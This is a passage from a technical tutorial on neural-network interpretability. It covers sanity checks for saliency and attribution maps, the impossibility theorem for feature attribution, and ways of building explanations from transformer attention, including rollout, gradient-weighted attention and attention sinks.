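| Input shift | Adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer to cancel it | The map changes, although no prediction does |
| Logit shift | Adds the same function of the input to every logit | The map changes, although no probability does |
| Small input change | Adds a little noise to the input | The map changes a lot, although the prediction barely does |
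| Direct query | Changes one feature and runs the model again | The output doesn't move as the score suggested |

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation of what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They randomised each network in stages (17 for Inception), from the output layer down towards the input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. Randomising one layer at a time and leaving the others intact gave similar results.

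"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measures the similarity between two attribution maps in several ways. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, and the paper computes it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by average brightness, contrast and pattern. The last measure compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

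Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still recognisable in the maps after several stages, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a row of pixels across a handwritten digit has values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and a random network's gradients there are 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0, 0, 0.8, −0.5 and 0. The pen stroke appears in the right place even though the gradients are noise, and only the signs show that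 something is wrong.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they got more than 95 per cent of the training examples right. These networks had memorised their examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0. They argue that if a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

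### Why a map can resemble an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. They derived the resemblance for a very small network, which slides a single 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each location and adds up the results. Away from the image border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

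$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at locations where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient therefore depends only on which nearby units are active, and in a uniform area they are either all active or all inactive.

A gradient map can show an edge even when the model's weights are arbitrary. Suppose the brightness in a long row of pixels drops from 5 to 1 at one point. A filter computes −1 times the left neighbour, plus 0.5 times the pixel, plus 1 times the right neighbour, and the model sets negative results to zero and sums the rest. The filter's result is positive everywhere except at the last bright pixel and the first dark one. The gradient of the sum is 0.5 throughout both uniform areas, but 1.5, 1, −1 and −0.5 at the four pixels around the drop, so the edge appears in the map. With this filter, the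 gradient would not show an edge from dark to bright, but a real layer has many filters.

In this tiny network, guided backpropagation gives the same numbers as the plain gradient, because the signal arriving at each ReLU is always 1, so there is nothing negative to block. The two differ in deeper networks, where the plain gradient mixes positive and negative signals in proportions that depend on the learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle might apply to stacked layers. They also cite Nie, Zhang and Patel, who concluded from a theoretical analysis that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

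### What the verdict depends on

Later work has questioned how much a randomisation test can establish. The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. Integrated gradients fails on absolute scores and passes on signed ones, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$, one factor of the SSIM formula is

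$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, so the good SSIM scores of plain gradients may partly reflect how noisy they are.

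The similarity measure can also affect results for newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the staged test to an image transformer built to be interpretable and reported that the maps were more similar under Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than under rank correlation.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top down, because the lower layers still have their learned weights at intermediate stages. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of the VGG-16 image network, smooth areas such as water and grass did stay blank, while outlines and facial features kept their scores. Another problem is that randomising one layer of a network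 with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, left its logits clearly correlated with the original ones. If the model has changed so little, its explanation shouldn't change much either.

This objection is convincing for the intermediate stages but weaker at the end of the process, when no learned layer remains. The guided backpropagation maps in the 2018 experiments still hadn't changed by then. An analyst could avoid the problem by skipping the intermediate stages or by starting from the bottom, which destroys the learned features first.

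The result of the weight test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the correct maps for the two networks cover different parts of the same image. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The paper concludes that failing the weight test shows only that, for a particular combination of method, network and task, the network's structure alone can produce something that looks like an explanation, not that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

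Guided backpropagation also does well on other measures. Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and recorded the effect on the prediction, and guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Zimmermann and Loho (2026) got a similar result on VGG-16 in *Hidden Monotonicity*. The peak of the guided backpropagation map fell on the object in about 88 per cent of images, against 80 per cent for integrated gradients, and its map was about twice as stable. However, they gave guided backpropagation an advantage by choosing the best layer for it. Outlining the main object may also be enough to do well on photographs that mostly have one. If so, these scores are compatible with a failed randomisation test, and an analyst still shouldn't use the method to find out what a particular set of weights has learned.

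Passing the randomisation test proves less than failing it, because a pass shows that the map depends on the weights but not that it depends on them in the right way. For example, if someone multiplied every score in a faithful map by −1, the new map would change under randomisation exactly as much as the original. It would pass the test on signed or absolute rank correlation, even though it would present all the evidence for a class as evidence against it.

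### Changing the input encoding

The opposite check changes how a model is written while keeping its predictions the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) did this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by shifting the input. Suppose a unit computes $2x+1$. If we subtract 1 from every input, raising the bias from 1 to 3 cancels the shift. A black pixel with value 0 gave an output of 1 before the shift. Afterwards its value is −1, and the output is $2(-1)+3$, which is still 1. The gradient is 2 in both versions, but gradient times input gives the pixel a score of 0 in the first and −2 in the second.

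Kindermans and colleagues tested attribution methods on a three-layer network for handwritten digits, encoding the same images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and then from −1 to 0. Accuracy was 98.3 per cent with both encodings. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different ones. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps because the value for black shifted from 0 to −1 along with the images. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

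A shift can also differ from pixel to pixel, and then a uniform black baseline no longer helps. Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift that made the gradient-times-input map of a digit show a hand-drawn cat. For a pixel with value $x_i$, gradient $g_i$ and desired score $s_i$, the shift $m_i = s_i/g_i - x_i$ produces that score wherever the gradient isn't zero, since $(x_i+m_i)g_i = s_i$. The first layer cancels the shift, so the network's predictions don't change.

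For integrated gradients, shifting the input images mainly tests whether the baseline was shifted with them. A mismatch is easy to overlook because software usually rescales images before passing them to a network. After a common form of rescaling, zero represents the average colour in the training data, so an analyst who uses a baseline of zeros and describes it as black has misread the attribution map.

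Guided backpropagation passes this test even though it failed the weight test. Its result depends on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither.

### Logits that differ while the probabilities agree

A similar problem can arise at the output. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit changes no probability. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that this can still change the gradient of each logit to anything. Suppose network A has the logits $(3x, x)$. Adding $-3x$ to both gives network B, with the logits $(0, -2x)$.

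| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | $3x$ and $x$ | $0$ and $-2x$ |
| Probability of the first class at $x = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the first logit | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient of the first logit minus the second | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of the first log-probability at $x = 1$ | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The two networks assign the same probabilities to every input, but an analyst who took the gradient of only the first logit would conclude that $x$ matters a lot in A and not at all in B. The gradient of the logit difference is 2 in both networks, because $3x-x$ and $0-(-2x)$ both equal $2x$.

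The logit difference, or the log-probability when there are many classes, is a safer choice than a single logit for explaining a classification, because a class also becomes more likely when its rival's logit falls. Simonyan and colleagues' preference for logits over probabilities was reasonable for generating typical images of a class, but it is less persuasive for explaining a classification. Grad-CAM also usually starts from a logit, and *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how someone could modify a model to exploit this.

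Ordinary training does not require adding such a function, and logit gradients in real networks often do highlight sensible parts of an image. The logits can also be read as an implicit model of what images in each class look like, and Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the gradients look sensible because this model happens to match the data fairly well. They tested this by adding a term to the training objective that improved the match. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent, but the gradients became more structured and did better as explanations. Weakening the match had the opposite effect. A clear logit map may therefore partly show what the network treats as typical of a class, which can differ from what it uses to tell that class from the others.

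### Gradients with respect to weights and internal units

Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients with respect to the input, even if their weights differ. Their gradients with respect to the weights can differ, and engineers use those gradients to decide which parts of a network to remove. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, audited weight gradients by rewriting transformers without changing their outputs.

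An attention head multiplies two sets of weights, the query and key weights, and only their product affects the result. If each set is a single number, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 have a product of 6. The product's gradient is 3 with respect to the query weight and 2 with respect to the key weight. Weights of 20 and 0.3 have the same product, but the gradients are 0.3 and 20. Kim proves that rescaling heads in this way can put them in any order of apparent importance without changing any predictions.

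In 66 audits of text classifiers, the three top-ranked heads before rescaling and the three top-ranked heads after it typically had only one head in common. In the most extreme case, the procedure removed 22 heads from each of two versions of a sentiment classifier. The two versions made identical predictions before the removal, but four of the heads removed differed between them. Afterwards, one version classified 94.84 per cent of the validation sentences correctly and the other 50.92 per cent.

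Some model compression methods do this kind of rescaling in practice, adjusting paired weights as a first step. Kim found that balancing the pairs before computing the gradients gave the same decision for both versions in every audit. Multiplying each weight by its gradient also removes the effect of simple rescaling. In the example, both products are 6 before and after rescaling. Grad-CAM removes it in the same way. If a feature map doubles and the next layer's weights halve to compensate, the gradient also halves, so the weighted map stays the same.

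### Small changes to the input

The checks so far compare different models or different encodings. A map can also change when the model is fixed and the image changes imperceptibly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) presents attacks that manipulate maps in this way. Srinivas and Fleuret summarize this line of work by saying that nearly identical images can have arbitrarily different explanations. Nielsen and colleagues say that a map should hardly change when a small change to the image leaves the decision the same, but should change substantially when an equally small change flips the decision.

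The gradient is the slope of the output, and a surface can have a steady height and a rapidly changing slope. Consider

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$$

which is a straight line with tiny ripples. Its gradient is $1+\cos(100x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.031 raises the output by only 0.031, but the gradient falls from 2 to 0. With thousands of pixels, an attacker can search for a direction in which the slope changes quickly while the class score doesn't.

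Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, express this as a bound for a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth nonlinear function:

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert \le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures curvature, so a map can change quickly only where the function is strongly curved or the weights are large. The bound for integrated gradients also includes the slope of $H$ and the distance to the baseline. A ReLU has no curvature on either side of zero, but its slope jumps at zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly when a small change in the input switches a unit on or off.

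A gradient can be unstable and still be correct. In the example, 2 and 0 are both correct slopes at their own points, but neither describes how the output behaves over a wider range, where the slope averages about 1.

SmoothGrad can help if the noise is wide enough to average out the ripples. Averaging the example's gradient with a noise level of 0.1 removes the ripples almost completely and gives 1. With a noise level of 0.01, about 61 per cent of their effect remains. An analyst usually can't see the ripples in a real network, so it is reasonable to repeat the average at several noise levels and check whether the map stops changing much.

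Adversarial training instead changes the model, by training it on inputs altered to cause as large an error as possible within a small limit, so that its predictions become harder to disturb. Bhusal and colleagues found that this concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when random noise was added to the image. But when they measured how much the maps changed relative to the logits, adversarial training gave worse results on all three of their image datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the score for plain gradients rose from 11.0 to 13.1, where lower is better.

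Their remedy is to blur the activations slightly inside the network during adversarial training, which brought the figure down to 11.8. Blurring helped in all six combinations of dataset and attribution method, but the ordinary network still had the best figure every time, sometimes by a tiny margin. Accuracy also fell considerably. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, it dropped from 96.3 per cent to 70.8 per cent with adversarial training and to 66.6 per cent when blurring was added. The resulting maps also describe a different model, so this approach can't make an existing model's maps more trustworthy.

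### The impossibility theorem

An analyst may be unable to answer their question from a map that passes all the checks above. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a large group of methods and two common questions. A person refused a loan by a model may ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval. A doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a model's diagnosis. Both are asking what the model would do if one feature changed by a moderate amount.

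The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output change from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition for most questions of interest, but linear models don't.

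For example, if a function $f$ has one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness alone fixes that feature's score at $f(1)-f(0)$.

| Function | Integrated gradients score at $x=1$ | Gradient at $x=1$ | Effect of raising $x$ to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)=x$ | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, then falls with slope −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at $x=0.8$, then stays flat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
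| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three functions have the same score, but raising the feature affects each one differently. The last two behave identically near the input but have different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the family contains a model for every combination of score and behaviour near the input.

The consequence is a limit on any rule that uses the score to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. The rule's chance of being right on the worst model where the output rises, plus its chance on the worst model where the output falls, can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with a chance of 0.5 in each case.

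This is a statement about worst cases, and training might rarely produce the troublesome models. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for at least a quarter of the models in one very simple family, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested the methods by changing one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

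The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the features were single pixels and people usually read a heatmap by regions. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so reading by regions doesn't remove the problem in principle.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its scores. Summaries sometimes make the theorem sound broader than it is. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a separate 2026 paper, concerns rankings of strongly correlated features. Its argument relies on different models being able to fit the same data about equally well. One credit model might rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one on savings, so a ranking taken from one model may not hold for the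 other.

### Questions that an attribution can still answer

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Under their assumptions, integrated gradients can't do this reliably, because its scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, near the baseline. For a linear model, all the methods they studied recover the effect of changing a feature. By completeness, the integrated gradients scores still sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

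For larger changes, the most dependable approach is to run the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, the analyst tries $n$ random values in that range and answers yes if the output ever moves noticeably. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the range has width $\delta$, and the smallest change of interest is $\varepsilon$, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

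$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials give a 92 per cent chance of detection. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. Using an attribution map to choose which features to test first can reduce that number.

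## Turning attention weights into an explanation

An analyst can read attention weights without a backward pass or a baseline. But a current language model produces many weights for a single input, so making one heatmap requires deciding which weights to use and how to combine them. Different choices can give quite different heatmaps for the same prediction.

### How an attention head computes its output

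An attention head multiplies the representation at each position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To compute its output for position $i$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position $j$. This produces one score per position. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

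$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. As *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, dot products grow with $d$, and very large scores would saturate the softmax and leave almost no gradient to train on.

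The weights depend only on the queries and keys. The content that moves between positions depends on the values, which come from a separate matrix. After training, a position can therefore have a key that attracts a lot of weight and a value vector that contributes almost nothing.

### A head with three words

Suppose a head processes the words "film", "great" and "slow", each value vector is a single number, and the head's output is the logit for "positive". The scores are $\ln 6$, $\ln 3$ and 0. Their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

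| Word | Weight | Value | Contribution (weight times value) | Output if the word is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| "great" | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.06 |
| "slow" | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.73 |

The output is 0.06 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.56. "Film" has the largest weight but the smallest contribution in absolute value. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes each weight as a direct indication of how important a vector is relative to the others. Ranking the words by weight in this example would put them in the wrong order.

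The last column shows what happens when the analyst deletes a word and the softmax shares out its weight among the rest. Without "film", the weights of "great" and "slow" rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output more than doubles. In general, removing a word with weight $\alpha$ and value $v$ changes an output $o$ by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(o - v)$$

so the output rises whenever the word's value is below the current output. "Film" does affect the prediction, then, but mainly by taking up weight that "great" would otherwise receive. Its weight of 0.6 gives no hint that removing it would raise the logit, and neither does its contribution of 0.06.

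The output also doesn't determine the weights. Weights of 0.3, 0.41 and 0.29 would give 0.56 as well. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same output in a real attention head when the text has sufficiently more tokens than the value vectors have entries (64 in the model they studied). They suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and reading only the remainder, which they call effective attention.

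*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that this proof largely ignores the limited size of the key vectors, which restricts how many of the alternative sets of weights a real head could produce. Whether or not this objection holds, the head computed one particular set of weights, and the proof gives a reason not to treat every difference between two heatmaps as a difference in what the model did.

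### Scaling the weights by the value vectors

The simplest repair is to include the values. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score each position by the length of the vector it adds to the sum:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O$$

The matrix $W_V$ and the vector $b_V$ produce the value vector, and $W_O$ converts it into the form the head passes to the rest of the network. The three words score 0.06, 0.6 and 0.1, so "great" ranks first.

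Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes a separator token that marks where a passage ends. Earlier studies had found that many heads give this token very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. This is because the larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the product of the two stayed small. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary words (−0.06).

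Rarer words also had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. An analyst who looked only at the weights would have concluded that BERT's attention treats common and rare words much alike.

However, a vector's length does not show its direction. "Slow" scores 0.1 even though it counts against the positive class, and two long vectors pointing in opposite directions would both score highly but cancel each other out.

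### From one attention layer to many heads

How much these problems matter depends on the architecture. The first translation networks with attention were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a running state vector. Attention was a single extra step on top. For each output word, the network compared its current state $t$ with the state $h_j$ at every source word, using a small learned function:

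$$s_j = a^{\top}\tanh(Wt + Uh_j)$$

A text classifier of this kind has one row of attention weights per input and often passes the weighted sum of state vectors straight to the output layer. If that layer is linear, each position's contribution to the logit is exactly its weight times a fixed function of its state vector, as in the three-word example. This is still the contribution of the position rather than of the word there.

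A transformer has no running state and moves information between positions only through attention. Every position has its own query in every head of every layer. The version of BERT that Kobayashi and colleagues used has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a passage of 122 tokens, the average length in their data, produces about 2.1 million attention weights.

Analysts usually start by choosing a row of attention weights. BERT-style classifiers add a classification token at the start of the text and make the prediction from its final vector, so the natural choice is that token's row in the last layer. The other rows in that layer can't affect the prediction, because the classifier doesn't use the vectors they produce. For a language model, the corresponding row belongs to the position from which the model predicts the next token.

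Each head has its own version of the chosen row, so the analyst has to combine the heads or pick one. Suppose four heads give "never" weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and give "characters" weights of 0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Averaging puts "characters" ahead, 0.39 to 0.30, but taking the maximum puts "never" ahead, 0.9 to 0.5. Averaging can obscure a large weight from a specialised head, while the maximum can come from a head whose output has no effect on the rest of the network. Neither rule depends on which heads matter for this prediction.

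Choosing which layer's weights to use is also hard. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In the paper's examples, the classification token's attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer, even where the prediction clearly depended on the subject of the sentence.

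### Why a late weight does not refer to one word

The weights are nearly uniform because many positions carry similar information after several layers of mixing, so it makes little difference which of them a head attends to.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. They took the gradient of every position's representation with respect to every input token and converted the gradients' lengths into shares. The token originally at a position had a median share of 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. At 30 per cent of positions in the last two layers, a token other than the original had the largest share.

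These figures make the original word look more diluted than it is. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so after the first layer the remaining 69 per cent was spread over about 57 other tokens, an average of roughly 1.2 per cent each. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original token from 93 per cent of the final representations, using a learned linear transformation and a nearest-neighbour search. An attention weight on "characters" in a late layer therefore applies to a vector that usually still identifies the word but also holds information about the rest of the sentence. The weight doesn't show which part of that vector the head passed on.

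**Much of the information bypasses attention.** A residual (skip) connection adds the attention output to the existing representation, and layer normalisation then rescales the sum. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much of the result comes from other positions. For BERT, the average share was 97.1 per cent when they counted only attention weights and 85.2 per cent when they used the vector lengths from their earlier paper. It fell to 18.8 per cent once they included the residual connection and the normalisation.

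A heatmap of one layer can therefore make it look as if a position took nearly all its information from other positions when it mostly kept its own. Kobayashi and colleagues find this unsurprising for BERT, because most words in their inputs were neither masked nor out of place, and they assume that the model just reconstructs such words. They found more mixing at masked positions in the middle and later layers, where the model has to predict a missing word from its context. The share of information from other positions was also higher in a very small BERT (37 per cent) than in a large one (15 per cent).

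Their analysis leaves out the feed-forward network that follows the attention step in each layer and transforms each position's vector nonlinearly.

### Following the weights back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema propose attention rollout to trace information from a late layer back to the input words. They average the heads in each layer into one matrix $A^{(l)}$, mix it with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the layers together:

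$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

The matrix product is a sum over paths, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows on a small two-layer graph. The strength of each path from an input word to the final position is the product of the weights along it, and a word's score is the sum of the strengths of all its paths.

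Take a two-layer model and the words "never" and "characters". In the second layer, the position of "characters" gives 0.9 of its weight to itself and 0.1 to "never". In the first layer, it gave 0.8 to "never" and 0.2 to itself, while "never" kept all its weight on itself. After mixing with the identity matrix, the second-layer weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the first-layer weights of "characters" are 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on "never". The score of "never" is then

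$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.43$$

A heatmap of the last layer would have shown only 0.1 for "never". Rollout accounts for the information that had moved to the position of "characters" one layer earlier.

The result depends on the assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Under that assumption, other positions would supply 48.6 per cent of the typical BERT vector, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured 18.8 per cent. If attention supplied a fifth of each vector in the example instead of half, the score of "never" would drop from 0.43 to 0.18.

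To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema replaced the words of each input one at a time with an unknown-word token and recorded the effect on the prediction. In the verb task, the last layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout had 0.71. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each word, did about as well as rollout but is much slower. On a sentiment classifier based on a smaller relative of BERT, they measured correlations with input gradients instead. These were all low, at 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout's strong result in the verb task may therefore be specific to a small model and a task in which one word usually determines the answer.

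Rollout has a further problem in models that generate text. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which gives the first token an advantage that grows with depth. Suppose a text has three tokens and every head divides its weight equally among the available positions. After 12 layers, rollout from the last position assigns 94 per cent of the total weight to the first token, even though no head gave it more weight than any other available token. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend adjusting for the number of available positions before applying rollout.

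### Weighting attention by gradients

Raw weights, vector lengths and rollout each give the same map for every class, and their scores are never negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives many examples in which removing the most attended parts of an image made a model more confident in its answer.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, bring in the class by means of gradients. They multiply the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to each attention weight by a relevance score from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. A simpler version followed in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), which multiplies the gradient by the attention weight itself:

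$$\bar A = \text{mean over heads of } \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A} \odot A\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. A head that has no effect on the chosen logit has a gradient of zero and adds nothing to the average. $R$ starts as the identity matrix because each position initially holds only its own token. The update runs from the first layer to the last, and the explanation is the row of $R$ for the classification token.

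In the three-word example, the gradient of the "positive" logit with respect to each weight is the word's value. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.06, 0.6 and −0.1, and the negative product is set to zero. If the "negative" logit is minus the head's output, the scores for "negative" are 0, 0 and 0.1, so the map for that class shows only "slow".

The gradient is computed as if each weight could change by itself, but the softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so changing one attention score changes all of them. Slightly raising the score of "film" takes weight away from "great", and the gradient of the logit with respect to that score is $0.6 \times (0.1 - 0.56)$, or −0.28. Gradient-weighted attention gives "film" a small positive importance score, whereas this derivative correctly suggests that the logit would rise without "film".

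Chefer and colleagues evaluated the 2020 method partly by how well its maps outlined objects in photographs and matched passages that people had marked as the reason for a decision. Both tests measure plausibility more than faithfulness. They also removed parts of images and observed how the predictions changed, which gives more direct evidence about the model.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | What it still leaves out |
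|---|---|---|
| Average or maximum over heads | There are too many heads to show | Values, earlier layers, the chosen class |
| Weight times vector length | A large weight on a tiny vector contributes little | Direction of the vector, earlier layers, the chosen class |
| Rollout | Positions in late layers hold information from several words | Values, the measured strength of the residual connection, the chosen class |
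| Gradient-weighted attention | Heads differ in importance, and some information counts against the class | Evidence against the class, changes in other weights when one changes |

### Attention sinks

A heatmap of a language model's attention often has one bright column at the first token, whatever the text is about. This is an attention sink, a position that receives a very large share of the weight from many other positions. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in Meta's LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of attention heads. In BERT, the sinks are mostly classification tokens, separators and punctuation. In image transformers, they are often patches of plain background.

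A common explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no position holds anything useful for the current one. Training can solve this by giving one position a key that attracts the spare weight and a value close to zero. Suppose the three-word text begins with a start marker that has a score of $\ln 90$ and a value of 0. The marker receives 90 per cent of the weight, and the words receive 6, 3 and 1 per cent. This shrinks the head's output from 0.56 to 0.056, which nearly switches the head off. BERT's short vectors for separator tokens fit this explanation.

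The softmax explains why a sink is useful to the model but not how the model picks the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in a small language model from 2019. GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector $b$, the query bias, to every query, which splits the score, before scaling, into two parts:

$$(x_iW_Q + b)\cdot k_j = x_iW_Q\cdot k_j + b\cdot k_j$$

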